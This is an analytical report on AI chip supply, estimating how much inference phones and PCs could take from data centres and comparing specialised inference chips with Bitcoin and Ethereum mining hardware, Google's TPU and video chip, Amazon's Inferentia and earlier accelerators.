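If every phone and PC sold in 2026 could perform 35 trillion operations a second, as the iPhone can, their combined arithmetic rate would equal that of 24 million H100s. Data-centre chips sold that year amount to around 33 million H100-equivalents. IDC expects sales of 953 million phones and 227 million PCs in 2027, which at the same rate per device would equal 21 million H100s. Data-centre additions that year would exceed 80 million H100-equivalents if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

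Even 24 million is too high, because many phones are much weaker than an iPhone 16 Pro. Phones under $200 made up 533 million of the 1.27 billion shipped in 2025, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Some makers are also reducing memory to save money.

Memory size determines which models a device can run. At 4 bits per weight, a 4-billion-parameter model takes 2 GB and a 14-billion-parameter model takes 7 GB, which is nearly all of the iPhone's memory. Ten such phones have as much memory as an H100, but pooling it to run a 70-billion-parameter model is impractical. If half the devices have enough memory for a useful model, the total falls to 12 million.

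The total falls because a phone with a single user cannot batch, or process many queries at once. Bandwidth alone does not lower it, because the phone's share of an H100's bandwidth matches its share of the arithmetic. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect of batching on Nvidia's B200 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Going from one query at a time to 64 cut the energy per query from 6,449 to 548 joules and raised the GPU's power from 255 to 883 watts, which implies about 41 times as many answers per hour.

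Battery capacity limits how long a phone can run an AI model. Running a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, an iPhone drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per answer. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) lists battery figures for an iPhone 14 that work out to 12.7 watt-hours. A battery of that size would last 80 minutes at 9.5 watts, enough for about 130 answers. Heat is another limit, and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) notes that it affects how fast a phone's processor runs.

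Most people would ask far fewer than 130 questions a day. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) assumes 30, which would keep the iPhone busy for 18 minutes, or 1.3 per cent of the day. A data-centre GPU that is busy 60 per cent of the time works 47 times as long.

| Correction | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| None: shipments times peak rate | 24 million |
| Half the devices have enough memory | 12 million |
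| Devices work 18 minutes a day, GPUs 60% of the time | 250,000 |
| Devices serve one user, GPUs serve 64 at once | 6,000 |

The last figure is rough because it applies a measurement from one GPU and one model to all the others. Devices from earlier years would also add to it. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be only 0.2 per cent of the data-centre capacity added in 2026.

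### How many questions can small models answer?

*Intelligence per Watt* is the largest study of whether local models are good enough to replace data-centre ones. It covers more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, and about a million single questions. Half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. For the chat prompts, a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

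The best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered about 71 per cent of the questions, and it needs a machine like the 128 GB Mac. The headline figure of 88.7 per cent comes from picking the best of the 20-odd models for each question after seeing the results, which no real system can do. On the iPhone, the 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits answered 38 per cent of a smaller sample correctly.

The best local model from 2023 answered 23 per cent of the questions, the best from 2024 answered 49 per cent and the best from 2025 answered 71 per cent. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to better models (a factor of 3.1) and better hardware (a factor of 1.7). But the test machine's memory also grew from 24 GB in 2023 to 128 GB in 2025, and the best 2025 model would not have fitted on the earlier machine. Such progress will be harder to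 repeat while memory is so expensive. Phone makers' memory costs have risen by about 350 per cent since last year, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026).

Accuracy per watt is also a poor guide to energy use, because it leaves out how long an answer takes. In one test with agents, a Mac scored 3.7 times as high as a server with eight H100s on this measure but used 2.9 times as much energy per task. The Mac's absolute figures are also uncertain, because the study reports about 240 watts for the M4 Max's graphics unit alone, while Vinjam and Narukulla assume 40 watts for the same chip.

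Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a service that sends easy questions to small models on Macs and hard ones to a data centre. When the service chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, it used 64 per cent less energy than one that sent everything to Qwen3-235B. They attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than the Macs. A cloud company could run the same small models itself, in batches, and probably save more energy.

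### Later measurements

Guégain and Coignion compared an iPhone 14 and a Pixel 8 with an Nvidia A100 server, using models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They conclude that phones use about three times as much energy per token as a server that handles 100 prompts together. Their averages work out at 1.9 times for the iPhone and 2.9 times for the Pixel. These ratios exclude data-centre cooling, networking and losses in the phone's charger. With the study's allowances for all three, the ratios fall to about 1.3 and 2.0. The phones used less energy than a server that handles one prompt at a time, so the server's advantage depends on processing prompts in batches.

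Larger local machines can also use more energy per question than cloud models. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory used 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours per question, while cloud models used about 1.6 and answered more questions correctly. The cloud figure is an estimate from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A device can relieve a data centre that is short of power, even if the device uses more energy to produce the same answer, because its electricity comes from a home or office.

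### Could devices make new data centres unnecessary?

Vinjam and Narukulla argue that much of the current data-centre construction is avoidable because inference, unlike training, does not have to happen in one place. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits, they write, already runs at a readable speed on a high-end laptop. They estimate that moving a billion users' inference onto local machines would save 19 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

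This saving comes from an error in the paper's energy table. In the table, an H100 shared by 32 users draws 21 watts per user for 17.6 seconds, which is 0.1 watt-hours per question. The table then multiplies this by 32, although the 21 watts are already one user's share. An M4 Max needs 0.52 watt-hours for the same question, so local inference would use about five times as much energy. For a billion users with 30 questions a day, the corrected totals are 1.1 terawatt-hours a year on shared H100s and 5.7 on M4 Max machines. Including data-centre cooling and other equipment would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

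At the rate in the table, one H100 at full load answers about 157,000 questions a day. Answering the 30 billion daily questions would take about 190,000 H100s, or 320,000 if they were busy 60 per cent of the time. That is 1 per cent of the capacity added in 2026. Larger models and evening peaks would raise the figure, but most of the new capacity must be for something other than short questions to a mid-sized model.

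Vinjam and Narukulla also assume that the local hardware already exists. Their entry-level machine has at least 48 GB of memory, far more than most people's computers have. By the wafer ratios used for Corsair, making 48 GB of ordinary memory takes as much factory capacity as making 12 to 16 GB of HBM. Memory for a billion such machines would take as much factory capacity as the HBM for 42 to 56 million Rubin GPUs.

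The consultancy Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centres report* (2025) makes an even larger claim, that on-device AI could save 507 terawatt-hours a year. All the AI chips sold by late 2025, with their servers and cooling, would use about 175 terawatt-hours a year, so the claim can only make sense for a much larger future fleet.

Deloitte, by contrast, forecast that almost all AI computing in 2026 would take place in data centres or on companies' own servers, even with inference at two-thirds of the total. It expected sales of more than $50 billion for inference-optimised chips, including those that Google, Amazon and Meta design, and at least $200 billion for general AI chips. In Deloitte's view, NPUs can handle only simple requests such as summarising an email, while models that reason at length can use more than 100 times as much computing per answer. That multiple comes from Nvidia,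 which has a commercial interest in the claim, but measurements of agents support the general argument.

In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip, using a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were used per token. The agent solved 19 per cent of 500 real software problems, and each attempt took an average of eight minutes and 2.7 watt-hours. In one example run, the graphics chip reached nearly 95°C. Including failed attempts, the agent used 14 watt-hours per solved problem, so a large 100-watt-hour laptop battery would cover about seven. Newer models and laptops should do better, but the agent would still use battery power and memory needed for the owner's other work.

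Long contexts are even harder for phones to handle. The median input in AgentX is 88,000 tokens. At that length, the stored context alone would take about 11.5 GB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, more than the iPhone's entire memory. Compressing the context tenfold would make it fit, but the NPU would still take 40 seconds to process the first request at its peak rate.

Deloitte's forecast therefore fits 2026 much better than the argument for avoiding data centres. Local models are improving fast enough to take over more short questions, but agents are creating more work that needs large memories and shared hardware.

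### How to count device chips in a forecast

Device chips should not count as added supply, because nobody can rent the idle time of a billion phones to run a large model. The 24 million H100-equivalents in the naive sum are mostly in hardware that people bought for other uses, such as taking photographs and running apps.

These chips can count as a small reduction in demand on data centres. If local machines answered 71 per cent of the 30 billion daily questions, the share that the best single local model could answer, they would free about 230,000 H100s, or 0.7 per cent of the capacity added in 2026. If every user had only a phone that could answer 38 per cent, the figure would be 0.4 per cent. Both figures assume that people always send the device the questions it can answer, so an allowance of up to 1 per cent is generous for now.

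Any extra memory that makers install for local AI should count against this saving. Adding 8 GB to each of 108 to 144 phones takes as much factory capacity as making the HBM for one Rubin. IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and expects new factories to supply AI and servers first.

Most chips in cameras, cars and appliances belong in neither column. A car has to brake without the delay of contacting a distant server, so its chip does work that a data centre would never have done.

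## What cryptocurrency mining chips show about the speed of adoption

Dedicated chips made GPUs unprofitable for mining Bitcoin within about nine months of the first delivery. In mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, they had only an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of the market after four years. The main technical difference is that mining Ethereum, unlike mining Bitcoin, depended on memory speed, as decode does.

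### How Bitcoin mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Its users' computers keep a shared record of payments, and miners compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block. A miner combines a summary of the block with an arbitrary number and runs a function called SHA-256 on it twice. The result, called a hash, is effectively random. If the hash falls below a target value, the miner can add the block. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again.

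The miner who finds a block receives newly created bitcoins. This reward was 50 bitcoins in 2009, fell to 25 in November 2012, and halves about every four years. The network adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that miners together find a block about every ten minutes, however fast their machines are. In 2013 they therefore shared about 3,600 new bitcoins a day, and a miner with 1 per cent of the world's hashing speed earned about 36 a day.

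A faster mining machine raised its owner's income immediately, without the owner having to find customers. But because total mining income was fixed, each new machine also reduced every other miner's income.

### From ordinary processors to dedicated chips

Bitcoin miners went through four kinds of hardware in four years. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) dates the first public mining software for GPUs to September 2010. In June 2011 developers released mining designs for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The first machine with dedicated chips reached a customer on 30 January 2013.

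| Date | Newest hardware | Energy per trillion hashes, best hardware | All miners together, trillion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Ordinary processors | 877,000 J | 0.000007 |
| September 2010 | GPUs | 265,000 J | 0.012 |
| Mid-2011 | FPGAs | 43,000 J | about 3 |
| January 2013 | Dedicated chips, 110 and 130 nm | 9,400 J | about 16 |
| October 2013 | Dedicated chips, 28 nm | 1,500 J | about 1,500 |
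| Early 2015 | Later dedicated chips | 190 J | about 250,000 |

The energy figures come from *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020), which lists the most efficient hardware on sale at each date. The ordinary processor it lists is unusually energy-efficient. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) puts the efficiency gain from ordinary processors to GPUs at about six times, twice the gain shown in the table.

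The network rates from mid-2011 onwards are rough calculations. The first dedicated machine performed 66 billion hashes a second and earned about 15 of the 3,600 bitcoins mined worldwide on its first day, which implies a world total of about 16 trillion hashes a second. The other rates are calculated from Song and Aste's growth rates and Taylor's figure of 6 million trillion for July 2017.

Song and Aste find that the network's speed doubled every 38 days between early 2013 and early 2015. That pace can't have lasted the full two years, because the network would then have been faster in early 2015 than it was in July 2017. The table implies an average doubling time of about 51 days. By comparison, the AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

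FPGAs caused no such rush, although they used as little as a fifth of the energy of GPUs, and they cost more for the same speed. An open-source FPGA board cost $1,060 and performed 860 million hashes a second, while a $450 GPU from AMD performed 675 million. Taylor estimates that an FPGA took a year or two to become cheaper overall than a GPU. While FPGAs were the newest option, the network took about 261 days to double. The price of bitcoin had also fallen from its 2011 peak, so the hardware was not the only reason for slow growth.

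Dedicated mining chips used less energy and cost less than GPUs for the same speed. The first chip from the Chinese company ASICMiner was 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28-nanometre GPU and 4.4 times cheaper for the same speed, even though it was made on an older 130-nanometre process. By October 2013, even with bitcoin valued at its April peak of $266, a GPU earned about $0.65 a day for each billion hashes a second, while the electricity cost $1.42 at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. If every machine from before 2013 had still been running, they would have supplied about 1 per cent of the network's speed.

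### Why the switch was so fast

Designers knew exactly what their chips would have to do, because the hash function never changes. It also needs almost no memory. Each hash takes a few thousand simple operations on less than 200 bytes of data, so designers could fill a chip with copies of one small circuit. The software only had to send out block summaries and collect the winning numbers.

The market was also tiny. About 240 of Avalon's first dedicated machines matched the computing power of all the world's miners in January 2013, and the company had already taken orders for 300. ASICMiner planned to install 800 boards with 64 chips each in February, enough to match the whole network again. An inference chip has to compete in a market that is adding about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

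Entering the mining-chip market took little money or time. ASICMiner's founders started the company in July 2012, raised about $160,000 from the public in August, and had machines running by mid-February 2013. Butterfly Labs, an American rival, probably paid about $500,000 for its 65-nanometre masks. A large AI chip now costs about a thousand times as much to develop, and OpenAI's Jalapeño will take about 41 months to reach volume production.

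Buyers could recover their money very quickly. An early Avalon machine cost 108 bitcoins and would have earned them back in about a week at its first-day rate. They also had a strong reason to hurry, because each machine's share of the rewards kept shrinking. Taylor calculates that mining became 1.137 times harder every two weeks on average. A machine therefore earns this share of its lifetime bitcoins in its first *n* fortnights:

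1 − 1.137^(−*n*)

For a three-month delay, or 6.5 fortnights, the share is 57 per cent. It would be 81 per cent if doubling took 38 days, as it did in 2013. In the earlier example of an inference chip, a three-month delay reduced the saving per replaced GPU by only 28 per cent.

Early mining chips were made with old manufacturing processes, which left a lot of room for improvement. Fuchs and Wentzlaff report in *The Accelerator Wall* that dedicated chips went from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months. They calculate that hashing speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold from the first 130-nanometre chips to those of 2016, with better transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. Switching to a dedicated chip gave a large one-off gain, and nearly all later gains came from manufacturing. Makers of inference chips don't have this room for improvement, because many of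 them already use the same processes as Nvidia.

### Late deliveries and failed sellers

Butterfly Labs took its first orders for dedicated machines in June 2012 and planned to ship them that November. The chip needed four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every product. The smallest machine needed two chips instead of one to reach its advertised speed. The factory and the packaging supplier also caused delays, and the company took nearly a year to clear its backlog. Customers who had paid in advance missed much of the most profitable period for mining.

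A newer manufacturing process did not guarantee success either. HashFast and CoinTerra, two American start-ups, brought out 28-nanometre chips in late 2013 that used more than 1.1 joules per billion hashes. BitFury had reached the market months earlier with a 55-nanometre chip that its engineers had designed largely by hand and that used only 0.8 joules. By the time the newer chips arrived, BitFury had installed huge numbers of its own chips. Taylor says this helped put both start-ups out of business.

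Taylor counts more than 37 attempts to build dedicated Bitcoin chips by 2017. Few of the makers kept a significant share. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), Bitmain had 82 per cent of the market in mid-2024, MicroBT 15 per cent and Canaan, the maker of the Avalon machines, 2.1 per cent. These figures come from a survey of 46 mining firms, weighted by computing speed, in which American firms were overrepresented. Fast adoption of a type of chip is therefore weak evidence that any particular start-up making it will succeed.

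Many of the surviving companies designed chips and ran them in their own data centres. They didn't have to spend time packaging, shipping and supporting machines for customers, and they could start with chips that missed their specifications, which customers might have rejected. OpenAI has a similar advantage with Jalapeño.

### Slower gains on the newest processes

From January 2013 to September 2014, the energy needed per hash fell 50-fold. Over the next five and a half years it fell another six-fold, as efficiency improved by about 40 per cent a year. In 2014 CoinDesk described miners as "hitting the wall" because most already used 28- and 20-nanometre chips. Neumueller finds that progress slowed again after 2020, although the later Cambridge report describes significant gains since 2023.

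Slower progress in mining chips kept old machines useful for longer. Academic studies usually put the life of mining hardware at a year and a half or less, while the industry's own estimates are mostly three to five years.

A shortage of sites eventually limited adoption too. After China banned mining in 2021, miners had to move their machines elsewhere, and data centres ran out of space. Neumueller cites reports that even new machines sat in warehouses. Cerebras had a similar problem in 2026, when its systems were ready before the sites that would house them.

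### Ethereum: a function limited by memory

Ethereum's designers wanted people with ordinary GPUs to be able to compete with mining companies. They chose a mining function that reads about 8 kilobytes from random places in a large file for every attempt. The file grew to several gigabytes, too large to fit in the memory on a processor. A dedicated chip could leave out the GPU circuits that mining didn't need, but it still had to read as much data per attempt.

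Bitmain's first Ethereum machine, the Antminer E3, was due to ship in July 2018. To make its advertised 180 million attempts a second, it had to read about 1.5 TB from memory each second, nearly half an H100's memory bandwidth. BitMEX's *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* (2018) estimated that the E3 was only 1.4 times as energy-efficient as a GPU, and speculated that it might not contain a dedicated chip. By the same rough method, a dedicated Bitcoin chip was 521 times as energy-efficient as an FPGA.

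Even 1.4 was probably too high. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) collected more than 500 benchmarks of mining hardware, mainly GPUs. In those benchmarks, typical hardware in mid-2018 made 0.29 million attempts per joule, or about 0.25 after losses in the power supply and the rest of the computer. The E3's specification works out at 0.225, slightly worse than a typical GPU. The paper also found that one miner's 300-plus Innosilicon A10s, another dedicated machine, had a median speed of 374 million attempts a second instead of the advertised 500 million.

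Dedicated machines did improve. A week before Ethereum mining ended in September 2022, *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) put the average machine's energy use at 2.55 joules per million attempts and a dedicated machine's at 1.57. The average includes some dedicated machines. If they supplied 10 to 30 per cent of the network's speed, the GPUs needed about 2.7 to 3.0 joules, so the dedicated machine was 1.7 to 1.9 times as efficient. McDonald's benchmarks for that year imply about 1.5 times. Bitmain's more advanced E9 came out only two months before mining ended, according to *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR, 2022).

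The estimates of market share are informal. *What will happen to miners after the Ethereum merge?* (Kassab, 2022) quotes the head of BitPro, a company in the mining business, who put dedicated machines at 10 per cent, and a mining consultant who put them at 20 to 30 per cent. These figures seem to refer to the number of miners, so the share of computing speed may have been different. An opinion article on Coinlive puts that share at up to 20 per cent. GPUs clearly kept most of the market, but their exact share is uncertain.

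The market was large enough to pay for new chips. Miners earned nearly $19 billion in 2021, and Harper and Vera value the hardware in use in September 2022 at $8 billion. The small efficiency gain and the risk of losing the investment were both obstacles. Ethereum's developers had promised for years to end mining, and some users wanted to change the function to shut out dedicated chips. Another cryptocurrency, Monero, had made such a change in April 2018. BitMEX estimated that dedicated chips were 88 times as efficient as GPUs on Monero's old function, but the change left them with almost nothing to mine.

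When Ethereum mining ended, dedicated machines could switch only to Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency with a compatible mining function. GPU owners could mine other currencies, rent out their GPUs or sell them to gamers. But the main alternative currencies could absorb only about 16 per cent of Ethereum's mining capacity before the average miner stopped making a profit, and the eBay price of one popular Nvidia card had already fallen 68 per cent in a year. A GPU was still the safer purchase because it kept some resale value.

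### Which is closer to language-model decode?

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the function change? | No | No, but users feared it would | Yes, with new models |
| Data read from memory | Almost none | About 8 KB per attempt | Model weights and each user's context |
| Can tasks share a read? | No need | No | Yes, for weights, through batching |
| Software | Short and fixed | Short and fixed | Large, with tuning for each model |
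| Income | Automatic | Automatic | Depends on customers |
| Energy advantage over GPUs | 28 to 40 times at first | About 1 to 1.9 times | 1.5 to 1.9 times for Jalapeño against Blackwell |
| Share won from GPUs | About 99% in nine months | 10–30% in four years | Not yet known |

Ethereum mining is a closer precedent for inference chips than Bitcoin mining, because memory limits performance in both Ethereum mining and decode, and specialised chips gain less than twofold over GPUs in both. Forecasters who apply Bitcoin's adoption curve to inference chips assume a larger advantage than any chip with external memory has shown in ordinary batched service.

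Specialised inference chips could still spread faster than Ethereum mining chips did. Decode gives designers more options than Ethereum mining did, because they can build a chip around batching users or around storing weights in fewer bits. Some customers will also pay more for fast answers, whereas a miner gained nothing from completing a single attempt sooner. Ethereum's developers opposed dedicated chips, but OpenAI and Google design their own and can send their own traffic to them. They also avoid paying Nvidia's margin on data-centre GPUs, which Ethereum miners didn't face because they could use ordinary gaming cards.

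However, inference chips face stronger competition from GPUs than Ethereum mining chips did, which suggests slower adoption. The efficiency of typical Ethereum mining hardware rose by about 16 per cent a year between 2015 and 2022, so a 1.7-times lead would have lasted more than three and a half years. Leading AI chips improve by about 40 per cent a year, which would erase the same lead in 19 months. Nvidia designs its data-centre GPUs for AI, whereas Ethereum miners mostly used gaming cards. Nvidia did also make some GPUs specifically for mining. Inference chips also need far more software than mining chips did, and many of them compete with GPUs for wafers and memory.

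Ethereum's 10 to 30 per cent after four years is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast. It is probably too low for chips that large AI companies design for themselves. It may be too high for chips from independent start-ups, which have to find customers and support many different models.

Bitcoin mining chips are a better comparison for Taalas's hard-wired chip, because they also perform one fixed function with no external memory. But Bitcoin mining has used the same function since 2009, while a language model may be surpassed within months.

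## Earlier accelerators for AI, video and personal computers

Google began using its first chip for running neural networks in 2015, and that chip's successors now supply about a fifth of the world's new AI computing capacity. Few other specialised chips have done so well. Makers of general processors built some of the specialised chips' functions into their own products, and several well-funded AI chip companies of the late 2010s sold almost nothing.

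### Google's first TPU

From 2006 onwards, Google's engineers discussed special hardware for the company's data centres, but decided against it because the few suitable programs could run almost for free on spare servers. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), they changed their minds in 2013 after a projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. A conference presentation of the same work, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, put the need at two to three times the whole fleet.

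Google's TPU team aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs in inference, and bought GPUs for training. The TPU was running in data centres 15 months after the project began, while OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months just to reach tape-out. The engineers saved time by keeping the chip simple. It received its instructions from the host computer, used ordinary memory and lacked many power-saving features. Its card also fitted into a disk slot in Google's existing servers, so the team did not have to wait for new racks or buildings.

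Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Nvidia's K80 GPU and Intel's Haswell CPU on six programs that represented 95 per cent of Google's neural-network inference. The lower figure in each range is calculated with the programs weighted equally, and the higher one with them weighted by use.

| TPU's advantage | Over the K80 GPU | Over the Haswell CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per processor | 13–15 times | 15–29 times |
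| Performance per watt, whole server | 14–16 times | 17–34 times |
| Performance per watt, without the host computer | 25–29 times | 41–83 times |

The paper's headline range of 30 to 80 times the performance per watt covers comparisons with both chips, and only the bottom of the range applies to the GPU. Results also varied widely around the averages, with the TPU 60 times as fast as the K80 on one program and no faster on another. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for memory, as decode does today. The TPU could read only 34 GB a second from memory, and Jouppi and colleagues calculate that it would have been two to three times as fast with the K80's type of memory.

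The K80 was also a weak comparison. It had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, and on one program it reached only 37 per cent of its maximum output when it had to respond within 7 milliseconds. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that neither rival chip was the latest on the market when Google published the results, although cloud providers still mostly used them.

Nvidia closed much of the gap within two years. The TPU's peak arithmetic rate was 33 times that of a K80 processor but only twice that of the P40, a GPU from 2016 with 8-bit arithmetic. In April 2017 Nvidia published figures showing that the P40 completed twice as many inferences a second as the TPU, at 3.3 times the rated power. On those figures, the TPU's lead per watt had shrunk to about 1.7 times, roughly the same as Jalapeño's over Blackwell. Later in 2017 Nvidia gave its data-centre GPUs tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in hardware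 much as the TPU does.

The short schedule also made the TPU inefficient at low load. At a tenth of full load on one program, it drew 88 per cent of its full-load power, compared with 66 per cent for the K80. Its advantage over the K80 in performance per watt was therefore about a quarter smaller at that load than at full load.

### The TPU's growth to 2026

The first TPU could only run models, but the second, announced in 2017, could also train them. Google and Broadcom have designed seven generations of TPUs together since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was about 22 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide that quarter, assuming that the year's additions total 33 million H100-equivalents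 and follow the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year.

The average TPU shipped that quarter could do about as much arithmetic per second as 2.5 H100s, up from roughly 2.1 in the previous quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom also began shipping production units of the TPU 8i, a version for inference. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the TPU 8i's performance was at least comparable to Rubin's, but he was promoting his own company's product.

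By the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and Epoch AI attributes this to the TPU. Google has also found large customers for the TPU. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026) reports 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026 and access to about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027, if Anthropic's business continues to do well. Anthropic could get that capacity sooner than it could develop its own chip, because Google had already spent a decade developing the TPU.

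Google took 15 months to get its first chip into service and about 11 more years to reach its present share. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that custom accelerators as a group will be in 27.8 per cent of AI servers shipped in 2026, with their shipments growing by 44.6 per cent, against 16.1 per cent for GPUs sold on the open market. Those rates imply a share of about 24 per cent in 2025, so custom accelerators would gain only about four percentage points in a year despite growing almost three times as fast as GPUs.

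### Google's video chip

YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video a minute and has to convert each upload into many sizes and formats (transcoding). YouTube says it started its transcoding chip in 2015. According to a Protocol article by Max Cherney, reposted by Abachy, management approved the project in 2016, with about 40 staff. The chip, the video coding unit (VCU), was in service by early 2020, when the pandemic sharply increased viewing.

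In *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration*, Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues (2021) tested the accelerator on two compression formats, the older H.264 and the more demanding VP9. Their cost figure includes the purchase price and three years of running costs.

| Server | H.264 output, megapixels a second | H.264 output per dollar | VP9 output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Intel CPUs | 714 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
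| Four Nvidia T4 GPUs | 2,484 | 1.5 | – |
| Eight VCUs | 5,973 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| Twenty VCUs | 14,932 | 7.0 | 33.3 |

Google's headline gain of 20 to 33 times is for VP9 and compares its video chip, the VCU, with CPUs. The only available comparison with GPUs is for H.264, where the VCU processed 2.9 to 4.7 times as much video per dollar as Nvidia's T4. The T4 already contains a small dedicated circuit for H.264, so this comparison is with a GPU that was already partly specialised for the same task.

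At first, the chip produced video files that were 11.5 per cent larger in H.264 and 18 per cent larger in VP9 than those produced by software at the same picture quality. Engineers closed this gap after the launch by improving the software that decides how much data each frame gets. They also had to stop faulty chips from spoiling large numbers of videos. A failing chip often finished its jobs faster than a healthy one, so the scheduling software kept sending it more work.

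Even so, the rollout was quick. The chips handled half of YouTube's main upload work at launch and all of it by the seventh month. Google could move the work over gradually because its CPUs could still do whatever the chips could not.

Google used much of the gain to do more work. VP9 encoding had taken too much computing for all but the most popular videos, but with the new chips YouTube could produce VP9 versions of videos as they arrived. This makes it hard to say how many CPUs the chips replaced. Tom's Hardware's *Google Replaces Millions of Intel's CPUs With Its Own Homegrown Chips* reports analysts' guesses of 4 million to 33 million. A server with 20 VCUs does the work of about 42 CPUs on H.264 and 199 on VP9, so replacing 4 million CPUs would take between 20,000 and 95,000 such servers, and replacing 33 million would take at least 166,000. Ranganathan and colleagues drew their data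 from tens of thousands of servers, which makes the lower guess conceivable. But Google would never have bought many of those CPUs, because without the chips it would not have made the extra VP9 files.

An independent company has also succeeded with video chips. NETINT, founded in 2015, sells them to other companies and had about 160 engineers and a second-generation product when SemiAnalysis profiled it. Its chips processed over 200 billion minutes of video in 2021. YouTube received about 16 billion minutes of video a year, based on 500 hours uploaded per minute, and would have produced up to 240 billion if it made 15 versions of each upload. The two companies may count minutes differently, but NETINT's chips were clearly in substantial commercial use.

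### Amazon's Inferentia

Amazon announced Inferentia, a chip only for inference, in 2018 and began renting it to cloud customers in December 2019. It advertised up to 40 per cent lower cost per inference than its servers with Nvidia's T4, or up to 1.7 times as much work per dollar. In November 2020 the company said it had moved most of the inference for Alexa, its voice assistant, from GPUs to Inferentia and cut the cost by 30 per cent, which is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much work per dollar.

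A second Inferentia followed in 2023, but by then Amazon also had Trainium, designed mainly for training. The first Trainium and the second Inferentia use the same type of processing core, so there was little technical reason to keep two product lines. Amazon has since used newer Trainium chips for inference too. Epoch AI's estimates of the factory inputs used for Amazon's AI chips in 2024 and 2025 cover only Trainium.

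Inferentia was a useful product that became part of a more general one. Google's TPU line broadened in the same way in 2017, although Google later brought back versions tuned for inference. A company that designs both training and inference chips can merge them to avoid much of a second fixed cost, and can then switch the merged chip between the two jobs as demand changes. An inference-only chip therefore needs a large enough advantage to justify a separate design, even at a company that runs a lot of inference.

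### Functions that moved into general chips

Personal computers of the 1980s had a slot for a maths coprocessor, a second chip for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers. Intel introduced its 8087 in 1980 and advertised that it did this arithmetic up to about 100 times as fast as the main processor alone. Most programs sped up much less because they did little of this arithmetic.

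In 1989 Intel built floating-point arithmetic into its 486 processor. Its earlier 8087 coprocessor had about 45,000 transistors and the 486 had 1.2 million, so an equivalent circuit would have used less than 4 per cent of the newer chip's transistors. Intel sold a cheaper 486 without floating-point arithmetic from 1991, but every Pentium had it from 1993. Intel lost little, since it made both processors and coprocessors. Independent coprocessor makers such as Weitek and Cyrix lost their market, and Cyrix turned to making complete processors.

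The physics card had a much shorter life. Ageia, an American start-up, began selling its PhysX card in 2006 to calculate how objects in computer games fall, collide and break. According to *NVIDIA Acquires AGEIA* (Wilson, 2008), developers could not assume that players had the card, so they used it only for extras such as more debris in explosions. Players therefore had little reason to buy one. DV Hardware wrote that the card had not become popular after almost two years on sale. There is no reliable public figure for how many Ageia sold.

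Nvidia bought Ageia in February 2008. PC Perspective's *Physics Still in Turmoil* (2008) put the rumoured asking price at about $150 million. Nvidia counted more than 140 games on sale or in development that used Ageia's software, but many were for consoles that could not take the card. In August 2008, a little over two years after the card's launch, Nvidia released drivers that ran the software on its own recent GPUs.

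Wilson thought the card was probably better than a GPU at complicated physics. It still failed, because GPUs were good enough for the effects developers used, and many players already owned one. A general chip can therefore displace a specialised one without matching its performance.

### Nervana, Graphcore and Wave Computing

Nervana raised about $25 million before Intel bought it in 2016, reportedly for $350 million to $400 million. Intel promised the first Nervana chip for 2017 but did not launch commercial products until November 2019. A month later it paid about $2 billion for a rival, Habana Labs, whose chips became the Gaudi line. In early 2020 Intel stopped developing Nervana's training chip and began to phase out the inference version. It never reported separate revenue for either chip.

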